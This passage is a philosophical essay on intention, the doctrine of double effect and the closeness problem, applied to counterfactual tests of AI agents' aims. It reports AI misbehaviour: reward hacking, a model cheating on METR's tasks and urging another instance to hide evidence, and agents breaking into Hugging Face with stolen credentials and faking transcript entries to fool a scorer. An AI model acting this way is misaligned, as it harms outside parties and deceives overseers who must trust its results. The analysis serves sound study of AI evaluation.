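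Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with the explosive until the user named it, just as Louis did not know the pedestrian was his uncle. In that case, it did not intend to teach anyone about explosives. Or it may have understood the text from the start, and the mention of the explosive may have led it to give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. Ward and colleagues think GPT-4 might then have intended the original translation to instruct the user.

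A third message could test whether GPT-4 refused because the user mentioned the explosive. In it, the user would name the explosive but say that they don't know how to make it. If GPT-4 still refused, the guarantee would not explain the earlier refusal. Ward and colleagues report no such control, though it would not distinguish between their two explanations, because both predict a refusal whenever the user names the explosive. Their definition also doesn't take into account how the behaviour changes. An agent that wanted to inform the user might say that a translation was now unnecessary, whereas GPT-4 said that it couldn't help.

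The trial shows a general problem with using prompts to run counterfactual tests. Fixing an outcome in a causal model doesn't change the agent's utilities. But a language model gets both its information and its instructions from the prompt, so a sentence that fixes an outcome may also change what the model is trying to do. If it does, the tester learns how behaviour differs between two goals but doesn't learn what the original goal was.

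Research on reward hacking illustrates how hard it is to predict the effect of a prompt. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the way a task is scored. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) lists rates of reward hacking for different wordings of a prompt. The rate was 80% with the original wording and 95% with an added request to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended. If the figures come from few runs, the increase may be due to chance, but the request did not stop the hacking.

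*Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* describes a similar result from four scenarios, including a chess game and a threatened shutdown. Of five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, OpenAI's o3 hacked by far the most, often even after being told not to. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged what counted as hacking and was also one of the models tested, so the exact ranking is somewhat uncertain.

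Cheating after such a request doesn't show that a model intends to disobey. The request doesn't separate the score from the harm, because cheating still produces a high score and that score still misleads anyone who relies on it. A model that aimed only for the score would cheat under both wordings. So might a model that aimed to defy its instructions, or one that failed to recognize that its shortcut violated them.

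A model can also exploit its scoring without aiming at a score. MIRI describes a reward model, a program that scores outputs during training, that gave higher scores to outputs mentioning goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with it learned to mention creatures, and OpenAI used their outputs to train further models, which made the habit worse. If a tester guaranteed such a model a high score, it might well keep mentioning goblins. By the guarantee form of the test, it would then not have been mentioning them for the sake of the score. That is probably right, even though the scores explain how it acquired the habit.

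In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that a model that learned to hack its reward during training also behaved deceptively and attempted sabotage in other situations. When the training prompts instead described the hacking as acceptable, the model still learned to hack, but much of the bad behaviour elsewhere disappeared.

This experiment comes closer than the others to separating the score from the harm. Giving the model permission to hack leaves the reward in place, but hacking no longer goes against its designers' wishes. The two versions of the model hacked in the same way, so a tester who watched only the hacking would have missed the difference between them. But the result doesn't show that the version without permission hacked to defy its designers. It may have hacked only for the reward and, in doing so against their wishes, learned habits that affected its behaviour elsewhere.

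The improvement may also be less complete than it looks. According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), common interventions can hide this kind of misbehaviour, so that it reappears only when the context contains certain triggers. A tester who finds that a model behaves well under one prompt therefore can't assume it would do so under another.

### When the model recognises a test

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found a lot of cheating when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Some attempts exposed information about hidden tests or extracted the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard set-up. The estimate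 depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

| How the cheating attempts count | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement, but they show how much undetected cheating could have harmed the evaluation. An evaluator who mistakenly counted every cheat as a success would have produced an estimate more than twenty times as long as the one from METR's usual method.

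Every successful cheat by GPT-5.6 Sol produced both a passing result and a false impression of its ability, so it would be wrong to infer that the model intended to make METR overestimate it. METR separated the two when it caught an attempt and marked it as a failure, but only after the model had acted. The model may have wanted to pass, to finish the task by any route it found, or to appear more capable than it was. METR did not have to choose between these descriptions because it defines cheating by the model's behavior, as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task disallows. It adds that the wording of the prompts and task instructions can influence how often it observes cheating.

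METR also saw the model reason about the evaluation environment and show considerable awareness of its situation. This creates a separate difficulty for counterfactual tests, because a guarantee can affect an agent's decision only if the agent believes it. If a tester tells a model that it has already received full marks and the model cheats anyway, the model may have had some aim other than the marks, or it may have thought the message was part of the test and the marks were still undecided.

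Recognizing a test can also make a model look better than it is. If the agent in the plant suspected that someone had uncovered the sensor as a test, it might repair the cooling system because it expected to be watched. The tester would conclude that the agent wanted a cool plant. To rule this out, the tester would have to separate the temperature from the reading while convincing the agent that nobody was watching.

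METR regards GPT-5.6 Sol's fairly open misbehaviour as reassuring evidence that OpenAI could detect worse tendencies. It might become more concerned if later models showed much less misbehaviour, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. In some incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to get another instance to conceal evidence of its misbehaviour. METR's own tests focused on what the model could do, so they provide only limited evidence about its aims. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

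### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each agent was supposed to exploit a specific flaw in a program and retrieve a secret string as proof. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a shared message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and had access to about 1,300 transcripts.

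The benchmark's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. Most of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had impossible tasks. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* quotes a passage in which OpenAI lists reward hacking and persistence on seemingly impossible tasks among the four patterns that contributed to the incident.

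Impossible tasks separate a proxy, the score, from what the designers want, because an agent can't exploit the intended flaw but may still be able to get a passing score. An agent that cared only about solving the task properly would have had no reason to fool the scorer. Many of the agents kept trying to fool it, which is good evidence that they wanted a pass, for themselves or for others. An earlier incident is more ambiguous. In May, according to OpenAI, an agent in training left a note asking other agents to upload a file that it needed but couldn't reach. The file would have helped it do the task properly as well as get a good score.

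Within hours of setting up their message board in July, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret strings without exploiting the programs. But they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject a string obtained this way. OpenAI used no such scorer, and the agents could have passed by submitting the strings. Instead, they searched for ways to make their results look legitimate, and hoped to learn more about how the scorer worked from private data at Hugging Face.

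When METR called for investigations into the "motives" behind such incidents, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* described OpenAI's agents as having broken in to steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues later concluded that learning how to trick the scorer seemed to matter more to the agents. They examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of recruitment, allowing each several motives. They found an interest in the scorer in 97 and an interest in solutions, or in records of other agents' runs, in 89. The scorer was the primary motive for around 60% and solutions or records for roughly 30%. They warn that the two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent could want records of other runs for clues about the scorer, and that they lacked time to check the classifications carefully.

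These figures concern what the agents hoped to gain from the break-in, not whether they intended the break-in itself. Whether an agent broke in to learn about the scorer or to find solutions, gaining access to the data would be a means. OpenAI calls the agents' actions "unintended", presumably meaning that OpenAI did not intend them. It also calls them a "byproduct" of the agents' attempts to solve the evaluations, which suggests a side effect. But OpenAI also writes that the agents attacked Hugging Face "in pursuit of their goal of solving the evaluation tasks", which describes a means.

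The closeness problem arises when we ask what the agents' means was. An intrusion is access without the owner's permission. The agents needed to read certain files, so their plan required the access but not the lack of permission. That lack was already a fact when they arrived, just as the plant was already hot before the agent altered the sensor. A causal model with one variable for "unauthorised access" would imply that the agents intended the intrusion, while a model with separate variables for the access and the lack of permission would imply that they intended only the access.

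Some evidence suggests that the agents were indifferent to whether they had permission. Before the main attack, some of them requested access to private datasets, and a few received it. An agent that wanted to break in for its own sake would have had little reason to ask. But not all the requests were honest. At least one agent chose a stolen credential for its request because the account looked well established.

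One could learn more by running the agents again with something changed. The table gives the expected behaviour of three agents with different aims, assuming they believe what the tester tells them.

| What the agent receives | It wants to pass by tricking the scorer | It wants a solution to submit | It wants to help other agents trick the scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full description of the scorer | Stops attacking | Continues | Stops attacking and shares the description |
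| A guaranteed pass on its own task | Stops attacking | Stops attacking | Continues |
| Permission to read the data | Reads the data | Reads the data | Reads the data |

The first two changes would help to separate the aims. The third would not show whether an agent had intended the intrusion, because access with permission is not an intrusion and all three agents would accept it. The most informative message might have been the true statement that no scorer would read their transcripts. If the agents had then submitted their strings and left Hugging Face alone, it would be clear that they had attacked only because they thought they had to in order to pass.

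Even these trials would have to account for agents with more than one possible motive. Of the 100 agents, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records, so at least 86 showed both. If either was a sufficient reason to attack, an agent that received a full description of the scorer would still attack to get the solutions. The tester would have to guarantee both the description and the solutions at once, as in Ward and colleagues' amended definition.

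Some agents also gave up their own chances of passing to help the others, for instance by running risky experiments and leaving the results on the message board. They often did this when they thought they had already spoiled their own attempts. Another agent decided against an experiment because running it might have prevented the agent from passing. A single aim, such as maximising their own scores, would not explain what all the agents did.

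Nobody could carry out such trials during the investigation, although AI agents, unlike governments and pilots, can usually be run again. Wijk and colleagues couldn't query the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't query it either. The investigation also excluded the question of whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

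The transcripts contain a few changes that resemble a test. One coordinating agent hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs in its evaluation, so that it could replace those programs with easier ones. When other agents found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. This suggests that it wanted access as a means of replacing the programs. The general decline in activity on 12 July is weaker evidence, because many agents stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended them.

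Other agents distinguished between access and further damage. One decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, citing the ethical risk, but kept using credentials it had no right to use. Damage to the machines was not part of that agent's plan. After Hugging Face shut the agents out, another assumed the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. This agent treated the loss of access as a failure to be overcome, which on Duff's account is a sign that it intended the access.

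### What the agents wrote about their reasons

A tester who can't change the outcome may still be able to read an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning that many language models write out before they act. Ward and colleagues tried something similar with GPT-4. They told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and asked it to write down its reasoning. GPT-4 wrote that it needed to get the user to say "monkey" first, and it moved on to "banana" once the user had done so. The written reasoning adds little evidence of intent here, because the prompt supplied both the goal and the order of the steps. GPT-4's switch to "banana" is better evidence that it intended the first step as a means.

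There is stronger evidence that written reasoning can be informative when a task is difficult. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes tests in which models could use clues. When a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, an automated monitor could almost always detect from the chain of thought that the model was using it. An elaborate plan is similarly hard to carry out without writing parts of it down, and the attack on Hugging Face took days of planning.

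The agents in that attack also seem to have written fairly openly. At least 20% of those that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% faked some entries, all in small tests. They wanted to deceive the automated scorer about their actions but did not seem to want to disguise their reasoning. METR credits OpenAI with not training its models against their chains of thought, because doing so could teach them to conceal their intentions.

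But evidence that a model used a clue doesn't reveal every reason for its choice. A preference that the model doesn't need to work out may never appear in the text. Even complete and honest reasoning might not settle a question of closeness. Several agents wrote that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task, and one justified continuing by saying that the task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Like an honest report from the agent in the plant, these remarks are evidence of what an agent knew but not of what it acted to bring about.

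Wijk and colleagues add that many agents joined the attack with no clear idea of how it would help, in the general hope of finding something interesting to share. Such an agent resembles Harman's bomber. It may never have considered whether it wanted access or unauthorised access, so there may be no further reason for an investigator to find.

The evidence about motives also depends on an AI model's reading of the transcripts. The transcripts were too long for three people to read in six days, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The researchers found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The 60% figure for the scorer as the main motive is therefore the model's interpretation of reasons written by other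 AI agents, some of which were running the same model.

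## Saying when a harm is too close to be a side effect

The cavers, the surgeon and the bomber whose victims need only seem dead can all pass the counterfactual test, because the deaths are not part of the strictly intended effect. One way to repair the test is to accept its results and add a rule that an agent who intends something very close to a harm also counts as intending the harm.

The rule has to count the cavers and the terror bomber as intending the deaths they cause, while treating the deaths near the munitions factory as a side effect of the strategic bomber's raid. If it also counts him as intending those deaths, little is left of the distinction between intended and foreseen harm.

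### Foot's closeness and Anscombe's facts

Foot said that the crushing of the child's skull and the child's death were much too close for the surgeon to intend only the first, but she admitted that the line would be hard to draw. In her favour, nobody needs a definition of closeness to see that the cavers' excuse fails. Delaney reads her as accepting that the notion must involve judgement calls if philosophical analysis is to be reconciled with common sense.

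If we rely on judgement alone, we will classify the cavers and both bombers correctly, but only because we already know the answers. Closeness in time and space is the wrong measure, because a worker leaning against the factory wall may die at the instant the factory is destroyed, and the strategic bomber would then intend that death. *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"* (FitzPatrick, 2006) discusses a suggestion, going back to Hart, that a harm is too close if actions of that kind invariably bring harms of that kind. Blowing people up invariably kills them and destroying factories does not, so this seems to separate the cavers and the terror bomber from the strategic bomber. But the strategic raid is also an action of the kind "destroying a factory next to a full school", and actions of that kind invariably kill.

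Anscombe answered that agents can't choose their intentions by choosing how to describe what they do. In a passage that FitzPatrick quotes, she writes that the circumstances and the immediate facts about the chosen means "dictate what descriptions of your intention you must admit". FitzPatrick's example is someone who aims a shotgun at a fleeing mugger's back, fires, and says he only meant to stop him. The shooter did mean to stop the mugger, but by killing or gravely injuring him.

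On this view, cavers who put dynamite next to a man must admit that they intend to kill him. A bomber who has no special bombs that only knock people out must admit the same. The strategic bomber is harder to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* says Anscombe held that choosing to kill the innocent as a means is always murder, while doing something else that one knows "as a statistical certainty" will kill them may or may not be. This leaves room to excuse the strategic bomber. But FitzPatrick takes her to have held in a later address that the distinction doesn't apply to inevitable harms, and philosophers usually stipulate that the strategic bomber can't destroy the factory without killing people.

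Anscombe was right that an agent's own account doesn't settle what he intends. But it is hard to decide which facts are "immediate". The strategic bomber's bombs will explode beside a school, and that seems as immediate as any other fact about his means. If he has to admit that fact, it isn't clear why he can still deny that he intends to kill the children.

### Constituting a harm and causing it

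FitzPatrick proposes a more exact rule, under which a harm is too close to be a side effect if what the agent intends constitutes the harm and does not merely cause it. He compares this to aiming at a spot on a target, which one can't do without aiming at the target, because the spot is part of it. The dynamite blows the man in the cave to pieces, and his being blown to pieces constitutes his being killed, so the cavers can't intend one without the other. The destruction of the factory only causes the deaths nearby, so the strategic bomber does not intend them, even if he is certain they will happen.

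FitzPatrick's rule compares what happens to things and people, not the agent's actions. When the driver of a runaway tram steers it onto a side track and kills a man there, steering the tram and killing the man may be the same action. A rule based on whether the actions are the same would count her as intending his death, and would count the strategic bomber as intending the deaths near the factory. Under FitzPatrick's rule, neither intends the deaths. The man's being killed, for example, does not consist in the tram's being diverted.

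FitzPatrick considers the bomber who needs his victims only to seem dead. He first answers, as Pruss and Delaney do, that the bomber's chosen means of making people look dead is killing them. But FitzPatrick sees that the bomber could reply that his means was only to hit people hard enough to make them look dead. FitzPatrick's final answer is that being hit by ordinary bombs in that way is too closely related to being killed for the deaths to be a side effect.

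This works if the victims die when the bombs hit them. But FitzPatrick also discusses a woman who cuts an attacker with a knife only to distract him while she escapes, foreseeing that he will bleed to death. If he dies a day later, his death is a separate event from the cut, so she intends the cut but not the death. Now suppose the bomber's victims fall unconscious, look dead, and die of their wounds overnight. By the same reasoning, he intends the wounds but not the deaths. It is hard to believe that a slower death makes the bomber less of a deliberate killer, so the rule gets this version wrong.

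Bennett's example of a politician who breaks up a trade union raises a related problem. FitzPatrick agrees with Bennett that the politician doesn't intend the permanent end of the union, and explains this by describing a blow in December that leads to a later collapse. But if the politician breaks the union up completely in December and it never reforms, there is no later collapse. The union's absence in December is the first part of its permanent absence, as the spot is part of the target. The rule then seems to imply that he intends the permanent absence, which Bennett thought plainly false.

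FitzPatrick accepts that there will be unclear cases and doesn't try to give necessary and sufficient conditions for constituting a harm. Delaney considers a rule of this kind and dismisses it, because metaphysicians can't agree on when one state of affairs constitutes another. He thinks it is "merely a matter of stipulation" whether the explosion in the cave causes the man's death or constitutes it. That seems too harsh about the cave, where there is hardly a later event for the explosion to cause, but it is a fairer complaint about the craniotomy. FitzPatrick usually says that the crushing of the skull constitutes the child's being seriously injured or killed, which is much easier to accept for the injury than for the death.

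The rule also applies where the victims are of no use to the agent. In FitzPatrick's example of area bombing, a pilot destroys a whole district to kill one militant in it. The civilians' presence is incidental to his plan, but he still intends their deaths, because destroying an area consists partly in destroying the people in it. FitzPatrick compares this to erasing a computer file, which erases the text in the file. He thinks terror bombing is still typically worse, because the terror bomber seeks out the deaths and uses them.

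The area bomber would have at least as much reason to drop his bomb if the district were empty, so he passes the removal form of the counterfactual test. This form usually detects means as well as ends, because an agent that loses an effective means normally loses a reason to act. FitzPatrick understates the test when he argues that such results show only that an agent doesn't want the deaths as an end, and leave open whether it intends them as a means. But the test can't detect a harm that comes with the means and contributes nothing to the plan. FitzPatrick needs his rule because no question about the agent's reasons will pick out such a harm.

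### The ordinary concept of intention

Delaney relies on how people ordinarily talk about intention. He thinks that when two effects are tightly linked, a rational agent can't intend one without intending the other. He offers two ways to understand this. The cavers might have a single complex intention to blow the man up and kill him, or they might have two separate intentions that always come together, in which case they adopt his death as an unwelcome end. Delaney prefers the second account. He admits that it doesn't fit easily with ordinary ideas about ends, but points out that people often say they intend to do things they don't want to do.

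The proposal gives the usual verdicts on the cavers and the two bombers without a theory of events. Delaney thinks the verdict on the strategic bomber changes if the munitions lie beneath a school and the pilot steers his bombs by the children's movements. The pilot then targets the children and intends their deaths, even though he gains nothing from their deaths. The same may be true of fishermen who find tuna by looking for the dolphins that swim above them, then cast their nets over both. But Delaney concedes that someone could plausibly say the fishermen intend only to cast their nets, and merely foresee the dolphins' deaths.

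This proposal is based only on people's judgements about the cases, so it is hard to find a case that it gets wrong. An unwelcome end is also a strange one, since the cavers would have no reason to try to kill the man if he survived. If intending his death makes no difference to what they would do in any situation, a counterfactual test cannot detect that intention.

Delaney contrasts his approach with one from Bennett's *The Act Itself*. Bennett suggested, without much enthusiasm, that two outcomes are too close if an ordinary person can't conceive of a way to get one without the other. We can easily imagine bombs accurate enough to spare the factory's neighbours, but restoring a person who has been burnt to a cinder is "sheer fantasy". Bennett's test classifies the cavers and the strategic bomber correctly, as well as the terror bomber if his bombs leave nothing to revive. Delaney objects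 that he can't tell how to extend it to new cases, such as the pilot who steers by the children. It would also make an agent's intentions depend on what ordinary people could imagine at the time.

### From what is intended to what is accomplished

Pruss allows intentions to be as narrow as Bennett says and changes what the doctrine of double effect forbids. In his version, an action is intrinsically wrong because of an evil that results from it if and only if the agent accomplishes that evil. An agent accomplishes whatever actually fulfils its plan, under every true description of it. If Marcus kills Cicero to help a rival writer called Tully, not knowing that Cicero and Tully are the same man, he accomplishes Tully's death. The man who shot the first mammal he saw in the zoo accomplishes the death of a human being, because that mammal was a human being.

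The facts fill in the details of the plan, so an agent who leaves them unspecified can still accomplish a harm. In another of Pruss's examples, a chief executive tells a subordinate to do whatever it takes to win a contract, and the subordinate bombs a competitor's offices. The executive accomplishes the bombing even if she didn't expect it. But in Pruss's view she doesn't intend it, even if she knows the subordinate will choose that method, because this knowledge doesn't help explain why she gave the order.

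The strategic bomber accomplishes the explosion, and the explosion causes the deaths. Since an effect is distinct from its cause, he doesn't accomplish the deaths, which is the usual verdict. If the terror bomber says he only needed the bodies to stop working for a while, one can reply that their ceasing to work was in fact the same event as the people's deaths, so he accomplished the deaths. Like FitzPatrick's, this reply fails if the victims collapse at once and die overnight.

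The cavers are the hardest case for this version. If being blown to pieces causes the man's death, they haven't accomplished the death. Pruss faces the same problem with someone who throws a large bystander in front of a runaway trolley to stop it. The impact on the bystander's body is part of the plan, but it causes his death and so is not identical with it. Pruss accepts that double effect doesn't condemn this action on account of the death. He thinks it is wrong because the thrower accomplishes a grave danger to an innocent person who hasn't consented. One could say the same about the cavers. Pruss also lists decapitation among the causes of death that are evil in themselves, and being blown to pieces seems to belong there too.

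Pruss admits that he has no account of how to count accomplishments. If every description picks out a different one, the doctrine permits almost everything. If an accomplishment can have many descriptions, we need to know which events are identical, which can depend on disputed metaphysics. He notes that if persons are distinct from their bodies, someone might accomplish the death of a human animal without accomplishing the death of the person.

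### Whether the doctrine needs a criterion

In "So Close, Yet So Far" (2015), Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless argue that every solution offered so far fails, and they take this as a sign that the problem can't be solved. Stuchlik's *The Closeness Problem* (2021) describes the critics' objection that intentions are so fine-grained that an agent almost never needs to intend harm. Defenders of double effect therefore seem to need a criterion of closeness, but it is extremely hard to state one that is neither arbitrary nor open to counterexamples. Foot and Delaney leave too much to judgement to avoid the charge of arbitrariness, and the victims who die overnight are a counterexample to FitzPatrick's rule.

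Stuchlik answers that critics have exaggerated the problem and that double effect needs no criterion of closeness. He had already replied to Nelkin and Rickless in *The Closeness Problem for Double Effect* (2017). His position is surprising because he also defends an Anscombe-style account of intentional action, and many people think the problem is worst for such accounts.

Other writers partly support his conclusion. FitzPatrick shows that the terror bomber's simplest excuse misdescribes his plan, so we can reject it without any notion of closeness. Pruss shows that an action may be wrong for other reasons even if the doctrine of double effect doesn't condemn it, so failing to condemn something terrible doesn't always refute the doctrine. This defends the doctrine well but is less help to someone who wants a test of intention, because finding another reason to condemn the cavers doesn't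 settle whether they intended to kill the man.

*Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* argues that philosophers have paid too little attention to the differences between versions of the closeness objection, and that a dilemma combining two of these versions remains unsolved. Chyrowicz (2023) writes in her Polish survey *Niebezpieczne związki* ("dangerous connections") that the debate seems deadlocked. She thinks the cases differ too much to fit a single principle, and that we should judge at least some of them individually, as Aquinas judged killing in self-defence.

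### The false reading and the ruined pumps

FitzPatrick and his critics wrote about humans, but his rule is precise enough to try on the agent that altered the sensor in an overheating plant. Under the counterfactual test, this agent intends the reading to be normal. We then ask what a normal reading constitutes in the circumstances. Since the plant is hot, a normal reading is itself a false reading, so an agent that knows the plant is hot intends a false reading. The agent had no use for the heat, but that is no defence, because the area bomber had no use for the civilians either. The heat causes the damage to the pumps later, so that damage is still a side effect.

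The rule also changes how an agent's knowledge affects what it counts as intending. If we look only at the agent's own variables, an agent that learns to distinguish the reading from the temperature can stop counting as intending a false reading. FitzPatrick's rule applies only when the agent knows how the two are related, so learning this makes the agent count as intending more, which seems right.

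Another rule would count any harm as intended if the agent considers it nearly certain to follow, say with a probability of at least 99%. This rule counts both the false reading and the damage to the pumps as intended. But if the agent instead repairs the cooling system, knowing that the noise will wake the people next door, the rule also implies that it intends to wake them. It likewise implies that the strategic bomber intends the deaths near the factory.

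Near certainty also depends on what we count as one action. Suppose an AI agent gives medical advice, and each reply has a 0.1% chance of seriously harming someone. No single reply comes near the threshold. But if the agent gives 10,000 replies and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one person is seriously harmed is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or about 99.995%. By this threshold, the agent intends no harm in any single reply but does intend harm in its policy as a whole. A vaccine maker likewise knows that a few patients will die of side effects, and Pruss uses this as a standard example of harm that nobody intends.

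Both rules cause trouble in a case that the plain counterfactual test handles well. Suppose an agent deletes the only copy of an audit log to free disk space.

| Rule | The false reading | The ruined pumps | The lost log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual test alone | Depends on the causal model | Side effect | Side effect |
| Test plus constitution | Intended | Side effect | Intended |
| Test plus near certainty | Intended | Intended | Intended |

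Deleting the file constitutes the loss of the record, so under the constitution rule the agent intends to destroy it. An agent that deletes the log to hide its tracks gets the same verdict. Overseers need different remedies for the two agents, so anyone who adds the rule should keep a separate note of the test's result without it.

The intention that the rule adds is also of little use for predicting behaviour. Chyrowicz sets out the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that an intention gives an agent problems to solve, rules out conflicting plans and guides its efforts. The terror bomber who intends to kill children chooses suitable bombs, blocks any operation that would lead to the school's evacuation, and changes course if the children move. Critics of Bratman have pointed out that the cavers do nothing comparable to ensure the man's death. The agent in the plant also does nothing to keep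 its reading false. If the plant cooled down halfway through the shift, the agent would leave the sensor alone and collect its reward for a reading that was now true.

### Harms that exist by convention

FitzPatrick limits his rule to natural connections, a restriction that matters more for software than for bombs. He imagines a university where a student with an F in any class is ineligible for financial aid. The F constitutes the ineligibility, but a teacher who dislikes the policy can give a student a deserved F without intending the loss of aid. FitzPatrick's explanation is that the connection exists only because other people made it, so the teacher can say that the loss of aid is someone else's doing. He considers insisting that the teacher does intend the loss, but decides to restrict the rule instead.

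Many harms that AI agents can do exist partly by convention. The agents that broke into Hugging Face read files without permission, and reading a file is an intrusion only because someone has the authority to forbid it. Under the restricted rule, they could intend the access without intending the intrusion, even though several wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task. If a display gives a normal reading while the plant is hot, the rule may likewise not count the falsehood as intended, since the reading is false only because the designers made that display stand for the reactor's temperature.

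If we drop the restriction, an AI agent that marks exams honestly intends every consequence that university rules attach to a failing grade. A narrower exemption might avoid both results. FitzPatrick's teacher says that she would prevent the loss of aid if she could, and we can test whether the same is true of an AI agent. Suppose the agent in the plant can warn the operators at the end of the shift, when its reward is already fixed and it would lose nothing by doing so. It has some claim to the teacher's excuse if it sends the warning, and none if it doesn't. This trial would measure whether the agent cares about misleading people, which is perhaps what we wanted to know, but not whether misleading them was part of the plan.

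Pruss's version doesn't need the restriction, because the facts determine what an agent accomplishes. The normal reading and the false reading are the same event on the display, so the agent accomplishes a false reading. But his principle covers only things that are evil in themselves, and a wrong number on a screen is probably bad only because of what it leads to. His version is more useful when one agent gives orders to another. If a coordinating agent told others to get a passing score by any means and they broke in to get it, the coordinating agent would accomplish the break-in. A company that gave its agent the same order might also accomplish it.

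### Who fixes the descriptions

The cavers could say that they only wanted to clear the passage, and others could challenge that description. Chyrowicz reports a suggestion by the philosopher Alison Hills that the cavers and the terror bomber do intend to kill, and are insincere if they say otherwise. We can't say this of the agent in the plant, because we stipulated its values and know that it has no hidden wish for a false reading. With a real system, the developers, an outside evaluator or a court would have to supply the description of its aim.

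These rules are easier to apply in one way, because Anscombe and FitzPatrick don't let the agent's own account settle what it intended. It therefore matters less if an AI agent gives no account, or gives one that its training taught it to give. The evaluator needs to know what the plan required, what the agent knew and what the facts were. The counterfactual test can help show what the plan required, and records of the agent's reasoning can sometimes help show what it knew.

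The evaluator must still decide what the intended effect amounts to. *What have I done?* argues that the best guide to the content of an intentional action is our ordinary shared understanding of what counts as doing it, not any metaphysics of closeness. People largely agree on what counts as killing someone, but they agree much less on whether an AI agent falsifies a result when it is told to make a program pass its tests and edits one of the tests. The company that built the agent might say it updated an outdated test, while a customer might say it faked a pass. The agent needed only the pass, so its plan fits both descriptions.

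Causal models don't settle the matter either, because their arrows represent causation rather than constitution. Halpern and Hitchcock's rule against logically related variables may even keep the harm and the thing that constitutes it out of the same model. The evaluator therefore has to supply a list of what constitutes what, and can add or omit items to reach a preferred verdict. Writing the list before the agent runs would make this harder, because neither the agent nor anyone who had already seen what it did would have a say in the descriptions. METR's definition of cheating, which includes using strategies that the task disallows, works similarly if the task's rules are clear beforehand.

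## Forbidding the involvement instead of the harm

Anyone who applies the constitution rule has to decide which events amount to which harms. Warren Quinn's version of the doctrine of double effect avoids this decision because it doesn't depend on whether the agent intended the harm. In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Quinn (1989) distinguishes direct from indirect agency. In direct agency, the agent deliberately involves someone in something in order to further its purpose precisely through that involvement, and this contributes to the harm the person suffers. In indirect agency, the agent either plans no such involvement for the people it harms or plans one that doesn't contribute to the harm. Quinn thinks harm caused by direct agency needs a stronger justification than equal harm caused by indirect agency.

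The terror bomber intends his bombs to hit the civilians, this serves his purpose, and it kills them, so his agency is direct even if he is right that he only needs them to look dead. The same is true of the cavers, who intend to blast the man out of the passage, and of the surgeon who crushes the child's skull. Quinn found it implausible for the traditional doctrine to permit craniotomy (Pruss 2020, *Quinn, Double Effect and closeness*). The strategic bomber does not intend anything to happen to the civilians near the factory, so his agency is indirect.

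Quinn's rule has an advantage over rules that redescribe the agent's intentions, because it leaves them as narrow as Bennett says they are. *Closeness, conscience, and best interests* (Black 2019) quotes the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood, who calls redescription "a fatal move" for defenders of double effect. Nobody else can change the content of an intention by finding a more convenient description if that content is a psychological fact about the agent, and if it isn't, it is unclear why it should matter morally.

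Quinn defends his rule on loosely Kantian grounds. He argues that direct agency adds to the harm an offensive presumption that the victim is available for the agent's purposes. He compares two groups of doctors who lack the resources to treat everyone with a dangerous disease. The first group treats the patients who are easiest to cure. The second leaves the stubborn cases untreated to study the disease. Some patients go without treatment in both cases, but only the second group makes use of the patients it leaves untreated. In Quinn's view, people who can serve a goal only by losing their life, bodily integrity or freedom should, other things being equal, serve it only voluntarily.

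### How much the rule covers

By itself, the rule covers too much. A court that summons someone for jury duty deliberately involves that person in its plans and so restricts their liberty. Quinn therefore applies the rule only to acts that would violate someone's rights whatever the intention behind them. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, argues that this restriction excludes too much. He imagines someone who asks a wealthy uncle to go out in a storm and roll up the car windows. There is a one-in-a-million chance that lightning will strike the uncle, and it does. The request was innocent if the speaker only wanted the windows closed, but not if the speaker wanted to inherit and hoped for the lightning. Since asking violates no right in the first case, it violates none in the second either, and Quinn's restricted rule can't distinguish them.

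Quinn's rule also changes the defence of some acts the doctrine traditionally permits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to shield others involves himself in the plan in a way that kills him. If someone else had pushed him, we would say that person intended the harm as a means. The soldier's act may still be permissible, since the rule only requires a stronger justification for direct agency, but one can no longer defend it by calling his death a side effect.

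### Jack, Mary and the optical illusion

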